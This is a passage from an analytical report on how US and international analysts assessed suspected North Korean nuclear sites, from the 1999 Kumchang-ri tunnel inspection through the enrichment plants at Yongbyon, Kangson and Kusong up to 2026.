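The team found a large tunnel complex with the digging almost complete. Nearly all of it was bare rock, and they saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or tried to hide any part of it. On the surface they visited an electrical substation, utility buildings and dams that were still under construction. The satellite pictures had therefore been accurate, but analysts had misjudged what the dams and tunnels were for.

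The report does not mention rock, soil or water samples, although its list of activities may be incomplete. Samples had been revealing at Yongbyon, but they would have shown little in tunnels that had never held any equipment.

American experts reviewed the measurements for a month, and the State Department published its conclusions on 25 June 1999. FAS reproduces them:

- The site contained no plutonium production reactor and no reprocessing plant, either complete or under construction.
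- At its present size and layout it was unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one like the reactor at Yongbyon.
- It was "not well designed" for a reprocessing plant.
- As a large underground space, it could support such a facility in the future after substantial modifications.

The department concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present". Two days earlier, Rubin had said that suspicions remained. He had explained in May that the Americans had negotiated return visits in case the first one found an empty site of uncertain purpose. A second team went in May 2000 and reported that nothing had changed, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). The tunnels were still empty and unfinished, and the North Koreans again cooperated fully.

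Later accounts state the finding more firmly than the original did. Froscher writes that the site was unsuitable for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which removes the difference between the second and third conclusions. NTI says the inspectors decided it was not a nuclear-related site at all. Pritchard said there was "no way that it was nuclear" and that a 2003 review had confirmed this. Gary Samore, who handled non-proliferation on Clinton's National Security Council, told Chinoy that the layout could not have served for plutonium or enrichment. The published conclusions do not mention enrichment. Samore and Pritchard may have been drawing on classified analysis, and they may well be right, but the public finding covers only reactors and reprocessing plants, and only the tunnels as they were in 1999.

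### Emptied, abandoned or never nuclear

Nine months passed between the newspaper story and the visit, and some people suspected that North Korea had used the time to move equipment out. Reporters put a version of this to Rubin at a briefing on 28 May (U.S. State Department, *Daily Press Briefing*, 1999). He replied that construction was not far enough along for anyone to expect equipment there, and that the United States had other ways of watching the site. Satellites might have missed a few lorries at night, but crews could not have stripped the foundations, linings and fittings of a half-built reactor back to bare rock without leaving marks. The suggestion that North Korea emptied the tunnels does not fit what the team saw.

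It is harder to rule out that North Korea had planned a nuclear plant and abandoned it when the secret came out. In 1998 analysts thought the work would take another two to six years, so a visitor in May 1999 would have found empty tunnels whether the DIA was right or wrong. The site had not changed by May 2000, which is equally consistent with an abandoned nuclear project and with a tunnel for some other purpose on which work had stopped.

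The measurements are better evidence. A graphite reactor needs a tall, wide hall, and the experts judged the layout unsuitable for such a reactor when the excavation was almost complete. Crews cannot easily fill in a large chamber. There is no evidence that North Korea meant to dig a hall later or changed its plans after August 1998, though either is possible. The case against a reprocessing plant is weaker, because "not well designed" does not rule out that North Korea intended to build a poor one. The public cannot check these judgements because the published conclusions give no dimensions.

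A different theory was that North Korea had wanted the Americans to find the site. According to a NAPSNet summary of an August 1998 article by Mark Hibbs in the trade newsletter NuclearFuel, American officials said the digging was so easy to detect that it looked deliberate, perhaps a way of pressing Washington to lift sanctions. Joel Wit of the Stimson Center also thought pressure over sanctions might be the motive. He argued that if the North had wanted plutonium, it could simply have restarted its existing plants.

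Wit's argument does not account for the appeal of a hidden reactor, which would have let North Korea make plutonium while still collecting fuel oil for freezing Yongbyon. Anyone who thinks the discovery was staged also has to explain why North Korea would have thousands of workers dig for years to create a bargaining chip. North Korea more likely used an existing project as a bargaining chip once the Americans had become worried about it. The former analyst quoted on Lewis's blog thought the North Koreans had found it useful to keep Washington agitated for a while.

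Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. Pritchard called the site a sensitive defence facility of an undetermined kind. One defector, a North Korean army major named Lee Choon-seon, said the tunnels vented fumes from a secret uranium mill under a mountain about 30 kilometres away. Venting exhaust through that much rock would make little engineering sense. His account also reached the public third-hand, when a Seoul magazine published a Korean translation of a Chinese interrogation report.

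### Why the analysts went wrong

Froscher thinks the DIA's conviction that North Korea was cheating probably contributed to its misreading of Kumchang-ri. He writes that people who are certain that secret work is going on somewhere are likely to find it even where it does not exist. Other agencies studied the same material and did not see a reactor, which is good support for his explanation.

The DIA reasonably believed that North Korea would cheat. North Korea had misstated its plutonium production in 1992, and by the late 1990s there were signs that it was seeking centrifuge technology from Pakistan. The DIA was right, but it had too little evidence about the mountain at Kumchang-ri. Confidence that a hidden plant exists somewhere makes any one tunnel only slightly more likely to contain it.

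American analysts had another reason to expect the worst. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and Froscher says they did not want to repeat the mistake. He also says that the agencies' opposing views on North Korea had hardened into institutional positions. Anthony Lake, Clinton's first national security adviser, said the president often received contradictory estimates on North Korea from the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau on the same day. Quinones suspected that the leak came from a pessimist in this dispute who wanted to change American policy, but he had no direct evidence of who was responsible.

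The judgement was also presented as more certain as it rose through the government. A former senior official told Chinoy that DIA briefers misstated their level of certainty and that "the further up the food chain they went, the more they dropped the caveats". Samore accepted the analysis and urged the White House to treat the site as a major issue, advice he later called "the biggest mistake I made in my career as a civil servant". Berger relied heavily on Samore, so the apparent agreement among several senior people mostly reflected one agency's assessment.

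These recollections come from officials who had been embarrassed, and they all blame the DIA, which has not given its side in public. A source told Hibbs in August 1998 that DIA experts had reached a cautious, preliminary view that the tunnels might have an industrial or military purpose unconnected with the nuclear programme. This contradicts Berger's memory that the agency was adamant. The two accounts could both be true if the agency's specialists hedged and the people who briefed the White House did not, but Hibbs had only one unnamed source for the claim.

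If the United States had bombed Kumchang-ri in the autumn of 1998, it would have hit an unfinished tunnel and probably ended the freeze at Yongbyon, where spent fuel under inspection contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs. It might never have learned of its mistake, because collapsed entrances look the same from above whatever lies behind them, and North Korea's denials would have persuaded few people. The visit took months of bargaining and some food aid, and it gave the Americans measurements that no satellite could have supplied.

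### The explosives site a kilometre away

In February 2026, Albright and Faragasso (2026), in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, identified a probable outdoor test site about one kilometre from the Kumchang-ri tunnels. Weapon designers use such sites to test the conventional explosives that squeeze a bomb's core, with natural or depleted uranium in place of the bomb material. The report describes a bunker with earth banks on three sides, a cleared pad and apparent blast craters 5 to 7.8 metres wide. Part of the bunker's roof was removed in early 2025, and the site may no longer be operational.

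The identification is plausible but not certain. Several North Asian officials had told the institute that a test site called Kumchang-ni existed, without saying where. Its analysts then searched the area around the well-known tunnels and found a candidate. Because they chose the area for its name and were looking for a test site there, the identification carries some of the risk that Froscher describes. Another group, Strategic Sentinel, had taken the same installation for a missile launch site. The craters and the site's resemblance to Yongdok-dong, a better-documented explosives test site about 15 kilometres away, support the institute's reading.

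Even if the identification is right, it does not overturn the 1999 finding. The American team was looking for a reactor and a reprocessing plant inside the tunnels, not an open-air pad for explosives. The earliest image the report cites dates from 2010, so the report does not establish that the test site existed when the Americans visited. Albright and Faragasso warn against confusing the two places. Their report is still a reason not to repeat the broader claim that Kumchang-ri had no connection to nuclear weapons, at least as regards the district since 2010. North Korea may also have found a use for the tunnels since the second American team left in May 2000, perhaps to store explosives, but the report offers no evidence of what is in them now.

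## Inferring a plant from purchases: uranium enrichment before 2010

American analysts had found a tunnel at Kumchang-ri but guessed wrongly at its purpose. With uranium enrichment, they could see by the late 1990s that North Korea was trying to buy centrifuge parts, but they could not connect the parts to a building. In 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was constructing an enrichment plant. By 2007 American officials had become less confident about the whole programme, and in 2010 North Korea showed visitors a finished plant at Yongbyon.

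### Why a centrifuge plant is hard to see

A modern satellite would have spotted the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It covered 44 acres (18 hectares) under one roof, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Centrifuges do the same work in far less space. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

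Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, works through the arithmetic for such estimates using the P-2, a Pakistani centrifuge with a steel rotor. Each machine produces about 5 SWU a year and draws about 200 watts.

- One kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium takes about 190 SWU, if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.32 per cent uranium-235 in the waste.
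- One bomb's worth, 25 kg, therefore takes 25 × 190 = 4,750 SWU.
- At 5 SWU per machine, that means 950 machines, or about 1,000 in round numbers.
- A thousand machines at 200 watts each draw 200 kilowatts.
- Existing plants of this type do about 10 SWU a year per square metre, so the hall would cover about 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court.

By comparison, the Yongbyon reactor can produce at most about 6 kg of plutonium a year, according to Braun, Hecker and colleagues (2016) in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework*. That is also roughly one weapon's worth. While producing it, the reactor gives off 25 megawatts of heat, 125 times the power the centrifuge hall draws. American visitors walking past in 2004 could see steam rising from its cooling tower.

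A hidden plant can be smaller still if it starts with uranium that the country has already enriched openly for reactor fuel at another plant. Habib calculates that making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from 4.4 per cent feed takes only 1,500 SWU, or 300 machines. They would draw 60 kilowatts and fit into about 150 square metres.

Operators can also get by with fewer centrifuges if they use more natural uranium. According to *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008), producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes 4,700 SWU with 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium, or 3,500 SWU with 20 tonnes. An analyst who knew exactly how much uranium North Korea had mined for the plant therefore could not work out from that alone how many centrifuges it had.

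### What escapes from the building

Centrifuge plants enrich uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when gently warmed. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in and lets little uranium out. Kemp adds that neither their shape nor their heat distinguishes these plants from other industrial sites in overhead images.

Centrifuge plants in Britain have released very little uranium. Kemp (2010), in *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions*, found that the three plants at Capenhurst in England together released about 0.015 grams of uranium for every thousand SWU. At that rate, a plant making enough for one bomb a year would release about 0.07 grams a year. One of the three plants did not filter its exhaust, and its rate was below the average. But Capenhurst is a single well-run site, and its later centrifuges were far better than the P-2, so a North Korean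 plant may well leak more.

Kemp thought that inspectors should look instead for the conversion plant, which makes the hexafluoride. Its pipes run above atmospheric pressure and do leak. Escaped hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, which does not occur in nature, so finding it would point to a conversion plant upwind. In his 2008 model, a small plant leaking about 10 grams a day would leave traces 200 to 300 km away at around one part in a billion of the dust on a filter, which a laboratory might just detect.

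His later measurements weaken that idea. He had based the 2008 figure on an American plant of the 1960s that lost 240 grams of uranium per tonne processed. The leakiest modern plant he measured, at Metropolis in Illinois, lost about 16 grams per tonne, and a well-run Canadian one lost less than 4. He had also assumed that no other conversion plant in the region would interfere with the reading, which may not hold for a country next to China. He could not name a laboratory method certain to work on such diluted samples.

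According to Habib, a sensitive receiver might pick up the magnetic fields from the motors of a thousand unshielded centrifuges from one or two kilometres away. An aluminium casing one centimetre thick around each motor reduces that range to about 100 metres, and a five-centimetre casing reduces it to less than ten. The aluminium tubes that North Korea tried to buy were 52 mm thick, according to trade reports cited by Habib. Anyone close enough to use this method would already have to suspect the building.

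By 2016 nobody had deployed a robust system for finding secret nuclear plants from their traces in the environment. The review article *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) attributes this partly to cost and partly to the ease of countermeasures. Intelligence agencies therefore had to rely on human sources and on the parts that North Korea bought abroad.

### Centrifuge parts and the Pakistani connection

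Froscher, citing the Congressional Research Service, writes that reports of North Korea buying enrichment equipment go back to the mid-1980s. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Siegfried Hecker (2010) thought that the work might have begun in the 1970s or 1980s but that North Korea made no serious effort to speed it up until the 1990s. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon four times between 2004 and 2010. North Korea sped up the work in the 1990s with help from A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme and sold its technology abroad.

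Hwang Jang-yop, the most senior official ever to defect from North Korea, left in 1997. In early 2004 he told American officials that before the autumn of 1996 he had heard of an agreement for Pakistan to supply uranium, enrichment technology or both, which he understood would let North Korea build "a few more nuclear bombs" while the Yongbyon reactor stood idle. This account comes from an essay by a former official of the State Department's verification bureau, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative research institute in Washington.

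Hwang's account was secondhand, and the essay is openly partisan. The department's intelligence bureau dismissed him, and one of its analysts said he had changed his story since 1997. The former official, who compared the records and found the two versions consistent, also accuses the analyst of omitting the most important remarks from his report. The analyst's side is not public. Later Pakistani statements support Hwang's main point. In 2005 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, admitted that Khan had given North Korea centrifuges. Khan described a swap in which Pakistan helped with enrichment and North Korea helped fit nuclear warheads to a Pakistani missile.

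In 1999 the US Department of Energy reported that North Korea was "at the first stage" of an enrichment programme in cooperation with Pakistan, according to a book by the Japanese journalist Yoichi Funabashi that Froscher cites. By the end of the Clinton administration, American agencies apparently judged that the work was still research and development. Robert Einhorn, who handled non-proliferation at the State Department then, said that they had seen North Korea shopping for items that could be used in centrifuges but also had other uses, and called the evidence "very, very spotty".

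### The estimate of November 2002

New information changed this view in the first half of 2002. Charles Pritchard, the negotiator who had rejected the nuclear interpretation of Kumchang-ri, wrote that what he saw in June 2002 persuaded him that North Korea had begun a programme to make weapons with HEU. Sources quoted by the journalist Mike Chinoy said the evidence included the purchase of a large quantity of high-strength aluminium tubing. James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, later said North Korea was planning thousands of centrifuges and that this was "not a laboratory effort".

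The tubes were 1,200 mm long, and officials thought they would suit a centrifuge with a one-metre rotor, leaving room at the ends for the bearings and motor. That made them a plausible outer casing for a P-2-type machine. Officials could not tell from the tubes how many machines North Korea had built or where it meant to put them.

Kelly flew to Pyongyang in October 2002. By his own account, he presented no specific evidence but told the North Koreans that the United States knew of the programme and that they would have to dismantle it before talks could continue. They denied it. The next day Kang Sok Ju, the first deputy foreign minister, surprised the Americans with an answer they took as an admission. Froscher describes the answer as ambiguous, while the Hudson Institute essay treats it as a confession that North Korea later withdrew. North Korea insisted for years that the Americans had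 misquoted its officials and that Kang had claimed only a right to such weapons. Even a clear confession would have left the programme's size and location unknown.

On 19 November the CIA sent Congress a short unclassified paper, which Froscher summarises. The CIA reported that American intelligence had recently learned that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials the year before. It also reported that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapon-grade uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps as soon as the middle of the decade.

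By Habib's figures, enriching enough uranium for two weapons a year would take about 9,500 SWU, or 1,900 P-2 machines. The plant the CIA described would therefore have occupied perhaps a thousand square metres and drawn about 400 kilowatts. The public version of the agency's paper gave no location.

The dispute immediately affected the plutonium programme, which outsiders could see. The United States and its partners stopped sending fuel oil, and North Korea restarted its reactor and expelled the inspectors. By the end of June 2003 it had separated the plutonium from the spent fuel the inspectors had been monitoring. Froscher thinks the Agreed Framework was already in trouble, so the enrichment dispute may only have hastened its end.

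### Confidence falls, 2003 to 2009

The CIA soon softened its wording. In later reports to Congress it wrote that North Korea had the "goal" of building a plant, and a 2003 assessment did not mention the programme. A US intelligence official told USA Today in 2003 that the agency was "not certain there even is" a plant. Jeffrey Lewis collected these reports in Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007), drawing heavily on the journalist Paul Kerr.

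Kerr's sources disagreed about how far the purchases had gone. A former State Department official said in 2005 that North Korea had probably imported enough components for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, and perhaps for 6,000 to 7,000. But he did not know how many complete machines North Korea had, and it might have lacked essential parts. A congressional source said it was making little progress in getting those parts. A former congressional staff member said the administration had never shown the relevant staff credible evidence of anything beyond research and development. The evidence was also thin for a conversion plant to produce uranium hexafluoride, the gas the centrifuges would have needed.

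Selig Harrison, an American journalist who had often visited North Korea, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2005 that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as established fact, much as it had over Iraq. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who ran the Institute for Science and International Security, reached a similar view of the large plant in February 2007. He compared the aluminium tubes with those Iraq had bought, which the CIA had mistaken for centrifuge parts.

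A few days later Joseph DeTrani, a senior intelligence official, told Congress that confidence in the programme's existence had fallen from high to the "mid-confidence level". American agencies use these labels to show how well the evidence supports a judgement. A classified assessment from the same period described North Korea's progress towards making enriched uranium as unknown. The Washington Times' *North Korea failures* (2010) pointed out that the downgrade came just as North Korea was promising to admit inspectors. A former official claimed that Condoleezza Rice had encouraged analysts in 2004 to soften their estimates to help the talks.

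Each side therefore accused the other of bending the evidence to suit its policy. The Hudson Institute essay describes the State Department's intelligence bureau as determined to avoid another Iraq. The bureau had been right that Iraq's tubes were not for centrifuges, and the author thought it could not bear to find that North Korea's were. He recalls an analyst shouting that there was no uranium work in North Korea: "If there were, we would have found it!" That would be a fair argument about a reactor, but it is a poor one about a thousand centrifuges in an ordinary building.

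More signs appeared in the next two years, though none led to a plant. By July 2008 investigators had reportedly found traces of HEU on documents North Korea had handed over, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The traces might have come from contaminated Pakistani equipment, so they did not prove that North Korea had enriched anything. In February 2009 Hillary Clinton, the new secretary of state, said there might be "some program somewhere" but that nobody could point to a location.

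North Korea itself then announced the programme. In April 2009 it declared that it would build its own light-water reactor and make the fuel for it. In June it said it was enriching uranium, and in September it said the work had reached its final stage. Most outside specialists still expected little of the programme. A North Korean official later reminded Hecker that nobody had believed them, "including you, Dr. Hecker".

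### What Hecker saw

On 12 November 2010 the North Koreans took Hecker and two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin, to the fuel fabrication plant at Yongbyon. Hecker had expected to see a few small cascades at most, but through the windows of a second-floor observation area he saw more than a thousand centrifuges in two long halls.

The hosts said each hall was about 50 metres long, and Hecker's party estimated the width at 12 to 15 metres. The chief process engineer said there were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and that they were enriching uranium to an average of 3.5 per cent for the new reactor. He said the rotors were made of an alloy containing iron and the casings of an aluminium alloy. He also said construction had started in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit.

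Hecker could not check whether the machines were running. The visitors had no instruments and little time, and the guides hurried them past the control-room screens too quickly for him to read the numbers. But the claims are consistent with each other. A capacity of 8,000 SWU from 2,000 machines is 4 SWU each, more than Pakistan's earlier P-1 design can produce and slightly less than a P-2 can. The steel rotors also suit a P-2. Two halls of that size have between 1,200 and 1,500 square metres of floor, more than Habib's rule of thumb would require.

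The aluminium casings match the purchases less closely. Hecker estimated that the machines were about 1.8 metres tall, whereas the tubes in the trade reports were 1.2 metres long. He was judging by eye through a window, and the machines may have stood on supports. Still, his report is not enough to show that the tubes bought around 2002 ended up in this hall.

Hecker thought that the plant and the reactor looked designed mainly for civilian power, but the same centrifuges could make up to 40 kg of HEU a year if the operators rearranged the cascades. He worried more that North Korea might already have another plant of the same size or bigger, set up to make HEU. It can take a long time to get so many centrifuges running stably, and he was surprised that the North Koreans claimed to have done it so quickly. One explanation is that they had practised somewhere else.

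Hecker later recognised the building as the former workshop for metal fuel rods, which he had entered in February 2008 to confirm that North Korea had disabled the equipment. American technicians were still working at Yongbyon until North Korea expelled them in April 2009, the month it said construction began. The builders then replaced the whole interior. From above, the building looked freshly renovated, with a blue roof about 120 metres long, on a site already full of industrial buildings.

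### What had gone undetected

American agencies had detected the enrichment programme but had not found the plant. An intelligence official told the Washington Times in 2010 that they had known about the enrichment work for years, and the public record since 2002 supports this, although their confidence had dropped. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, knew of the programme but said "I hadn't known about this specific facility before". Others in the government may have suspected the building without telling him, but no official later said so.

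The programme's scale is harder to judge. Hecker wrote that 2,000 centrifuges significantly exceeded his own estimate and those of most other analysts, but the CIA's 2002 prediction works out at almost the same number. If Kerr's source was right, North Korea had imported parts for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, which would leave 1,000 to 3,000 machines unaccounted for. Some of those parts may have become spares, broken in testing or never been made into centrifuges.

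John Bolton, who had run arms control at the State Department when the 2002 estimate appeared, took the hall as proof that the sceptics had been wrong. He accused "deniers" in the department of playing down enrichment to keep negotiations going. Paula DeSutter, his colleague on verification, made a similar complaint. They were right that North Korea had a serious programme, and anyone who had concluded that it was only research, because no plant had been found, was mistaken.

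The hall supports only part of the estimate. In November 2002 the CIA described a plant under construction that might be working by about 2005. The building at Yongbyon was still a fuel-rod workshop in February 2008, so it cannot have been that plant. Either North Korea was building another one in 2002, or the CIA had mistaken purchases for construction. Kangson, which became public years later, is an obvious candidate for a second site. But the evidence available in 2010 was not enough to tell which explanation was right, and Harrison's complaint that the administration had claimed more than it knew was still reasonable.

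Analysts overstated the programme in 2002 and missed the plant in 2010 because they relied on purchases. An order for thousands of tubes is good evidence of what the buyer wants but weak evidence of when the buyer will have a working plant, which depends on whether the other parts arrive and the engineers can make the machines run. When the expected plant did not appear, many analysts doubted the programme, though they had better reason to doubt the timetable.

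A fruitless search for a centrifuge plant should have changed analysts' minds much less than a fruitless search for a reactor. Suppose, using invented figures, that they began by thinking it 80 per cent likely that a plant existed, and that five years of searching had a 20 per cent chance of finding a centrifuge plant if there was one. Finding nothing should have lowered the probability only to 76 per cent. For a reactor, which the same search might find 95 per cent of the time, it should have fallen to 17 per cent. Any plausible change to the figures would still leave a gap between the two results. The sceptics had other grounds for doubt, especially the missing components, so some loss of confidence was justified.

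Knowing that the enrichment programme existed was of little use to an attacker without a location, and in 2002 there was no published site. By late 2010 the enrichment hall stood in the middle of Yongbyon, the country's most closely watched nuclear complex. An attack on Yongbyon might have hit the building because it was known as a fuel workshop, but the attacker would not have known that it had destroyed an enrichment hall, or that it should look for a second one elsewhere.

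Purchases can set a rough limit on how many centrifuges a country can build, as long as it needs foreign parts. Hecker thought only the supply of special steel, high-strength aluminium, magnets, bearings and electronics would restrict North Korea's ability to build more plants. But his hosts claimed to make every component themselves, and he admitted knowing little about what North Korean factories could do. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. If that is true of North Korea, the kind of purchasing evidence that first revealed its enrichment programme will become scarcer as the programme grows.

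## Identifying enrichment plants since 2010: Kangson, Yongbyon and Kusong

After Hecker saw the Yongbyon hall in 2010, analysts still suspected that North Korea had an older centrifuge plant somewhere else. Most now think it was at Kangson, although the evidence became strong only in 2024. Analysts suspected another plant at Yongbyon while crews were building it, and North Korea showed its interior a year later. A South Korean minister named Kusong as an enrichment site in 2026, but the public evidence for this is thin.

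### Kangson before 2024

Kangson is about 15 kilometres south-west of Pyongyang. A satellite image from May 2001 shows empty fields where the plant now stands, and one from April 2002 shows the main building going up, according to Albright (2018), in *Revisiting Kangsong*. (Kangsong is another spelling of the name.)

The first lead came from a defector, who told the South Korean government that there was an enrichment plant near where he worked but did not claim to have worked in it. South Korea treated his account as unconfirmed and by about 2016 had passed it to its allies, several of which began their own analysis. Albright made the suspicion public in May 2018 without knowing exactly where the site was.

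Two months later Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found a candidate. They noticed that the Japanese had used the name Kangson for the town now called Chollima, where they found a large building inside a security perimeter. An unnamed American official told The Diplomat, which covered the find, that the building was the plant, but Lewis said his team could not tell whether it was an enrichment plant.

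The intelligence agencies were divided too. The United States seemed to support the identification most strongly, and Albright describes the DIA, which had misread Kumchang-ri, as one of the most forward-leaning agencies on North Korea. One government thought that the building was not consistent with a centrifuge plant at all. Albright listed several features that did not fit:

- Some intelligence analysts credited the plant with 12,000 centrifuges. The building covers about 5,500 square metres, and Albright calculated that one floor that size would hold 5,500 to 6,300. Two rows of windows suggested a second storey, but specialists told him that a country building its first plant would struggle to run centrifuges on two floors.
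- Lorries and shipping containers stood around the building in images from 2009 to 2017. A working centrifuge plant needs few deliveries, and Yongbyon had no comparable traffic.
- The halls of a P-2 plant should stay at a constant temperature of about 20 degrees. Yongbyon has cooling units for this, but Albright could find none at Kangson, only some possible cooling towers 100 metres away with no visible pipes.
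- The power lines looked too small for such a plant, though builders could have buried the cables.

The building could also have belonged to a missile factory about three kilometres to the west, as some analysts once thought. But North Korea's purchases of centrifuge parts peaked in 2002 and 2003, just as the building went up, at a level sufficient for 8,000 to 12,000 machines, which supports the view that it was an enrichment plant. In August 2018 the IAEA said only that the site's size and construction dates were "not inconsistent" with enrichment.

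Albright concluded that Kangson was a reasonable candidate for an enrichment plant but that it was too early to treat it as one. He was right to be cautious. Kumchang-ri also had guards, suitable dimensions and a plausible date, and a government had once given him the names of four other places where defectors had reported a centrifuge plant.

### The photographs of September 2024

On 13 September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim walking between rows of centrifuges. State media called the site a production base for weapon-grade nuclear materials but did not say where it was.

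The location is still an inference, but a much better one than before. Lewis and Lair (2025), who had followed both the Kangson and Yongbyon buildings, matched the earlier pictures to Kangson. One of the photographed halls is long and very narrow, which fits a nine-metre-wide annex finished there in March 2024. In January 2025 state media published pictures of a visit to another plant, which Lewis and Lair identified as the one at Yongbyon, so outsiders could compare the two interiors. By June 2025 Grossi was referring to "the Kangson enrichment plant", though a year earlier he had mentioned only Kangson's likeness to Yongbyon.

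Lewis and Lair also estimated from the photographs that the main hall held 24 cascades of 164 centrifuges, or 3,936 in all, about a third of the number that some intelligence analysts had claimed. Albright's own calculation had been too high because he assumed that centrifuges could fill the whole building. The main hall covers only about 2,230 square metres, and offices and support rooms surround it.

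Some of the older doubts have faded, although the photographs do not show why the lorries were there. In March 2026 Grossi compared another building's cooling capacity with Kangson's, so the IAEA had evidently found cooling equipment that Albright's team missed or that North Korea installed later.

The pictures also do not show where North Korea does the last stage of enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities* reports that analysts could see no cascades dedicated to making highly enriched uranium. An earlier VERTIC analysis, which its partner Open Nuclear Network published as *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, also found that the visible cascades resembled known designs for low-enriched uranium, the kind used in reactor fuel. By Habib's figures, raising uranium from 4.4 to 90 per cent takes only about a third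 of the total enrichment work. The finishing cascades could therefore be in a smaller room at Kangson or Yongbyon that the photographers avoided, or at a site that nobody outside North Korea has identified.

### The new plant at Yongbyon

In mid-December 2024 crews at Yongbyon began digging large square holes for the footings of a new building, about 480 metres from the reprocessing plant. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) traces the work from satellite images. By April 2025 a two-storey steel frame was standing, and by 6 June the exterior was largely finished.

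Three days later Grossi told the IAEA's board that the building resembled Kangson. CSIS measured it at about 120 by 48 metres, against 115 by 52 for Kangson's main building. Lewis and Lair considered the interior stronger evidence. The new building had a central hall about 95 metres long. The main hall at Kangson, the first two halls at Yongbyon and the original halls at Kahuta, the Pakistani plant that A. Q. Khan ran, are all 93 metres long. A warehouse might happen to match Kangson's outer dimensions, but it would be less likely to have a hall of that length.

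The building's location gave some reason to doubt that it was for enrichment, and CSIS wondered why North Korea would build a centrifuge plant beside the reprocessing plant when its other centrifuges were about two kilometres to the south. But on 2 March 2026 Grossi added that the power supply and cooling capacity were also similar to Kangson's, and that workers were probably fitting out the interior. In April CSIS could see a probable standby generator, fuel tanks and cooling units. Euronews reported that Grossi, in Seoul that month, expected a significant increase in enrichment capacity but said that it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit.

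On 3 June 2026 Kim visited what state media called a newly commissioned nuclear material production plant (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*). State media again did not give its location. Grossi said five days later that the interior was consistent with the new Yongbyon building. In a report dated 28 August the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. Its analysts had compared the photographs of Kim's visit with satellite images taken during construction, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The photographs indicated cascades on both floors, and the IAEA judged that the building could hold up to 28 cascades.

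The satellite images provided the location that state media had withheld. North Korea could in theory have photographed a similar hall elsewhere, but only if it had built two such plants, one of which no outsider had noticed. Financial News (2026) reported that the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges the building contained, how well they performed or how often they ran.

In April, before Kim's visit, CSIS cited Kumchang-ri as a reason not to call any North Korean site nuclear without an on-site inspection. That advice applies less to Kangson and the new plant, because nobody had photographs from inside Kumchang-ri when the DIA reached its conclusion. It still applies to the newest building at Yongbyon.

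### The extension to the older plant

In mid-September 2026, crews began expanding the original Yongbyon enrichment plant, which Hecker had entered. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*, reported the work from commercial satellite images on 29 September. Grossi confirmed the work to the IAEA's board on 18 November and said the exterior had been complete by late October.

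The extension is L-shaped and eight to ten metres wide. In *Keeping up with the Kangs*, Lair, Ford and Lewis (2026) judge that it was probably built for centrifuges, although its position against the control rooms and over the old main entrance makes it an awkward place for them. Images taken during roofing show one open space without the small rooms that offices would need, and the existing control rooms seem adequate. North Korea had also fitted 12 cascades into the equally narrow annex at Kangson.

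*N. Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex expansion may boost weapons-grade uranium production*, in The Korea Times, reported that the Institute for Science and International Security also saw an open hall. The institute suggested that the hall might be designed specifically for weapon-grade uranium, which would help explain where the finishing cascades are. It also listed low-enriched uranium, support for the existing halls, and research as possibilities. The IAEA has not said what the extension is for. An attacker who struck the older plant would probably hit the extension as well, so its purpose matters more for estimates of production than for a target list.

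### Kusong

On 6 March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told a parliamentary committee that North Korea was enriching uranium at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. Kusong is a city in the north-west with many arms factories, and Kumchang-ri is nearby. Chung attributed the list to Grossi's statement to the IAEA's board four days earlier. The Korea Herald reported that the text the IAEA supplied mentions only Yongbyon and Kangson. An official in Chung's ministry later said that the government could not confirm that Kusong was a nuclear site.

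The idea goes back to a 2016 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, which identified an underground aircraft-parts factory near Panghyon, close to Kusong, as a possible early enrichment site but found no evidence that centrifuges still operated there. Bogle writes that North Korea was believed to have stored up to 300 centrifuges at what appears to be the same site. Even if all of them were running, 300 P-2 centrifuges would make less than 8 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, well short of the amount needed for one bomb. An old pilot plant would therefore not support Chung's claim that Kusong is a current production site comparable with Kangson.

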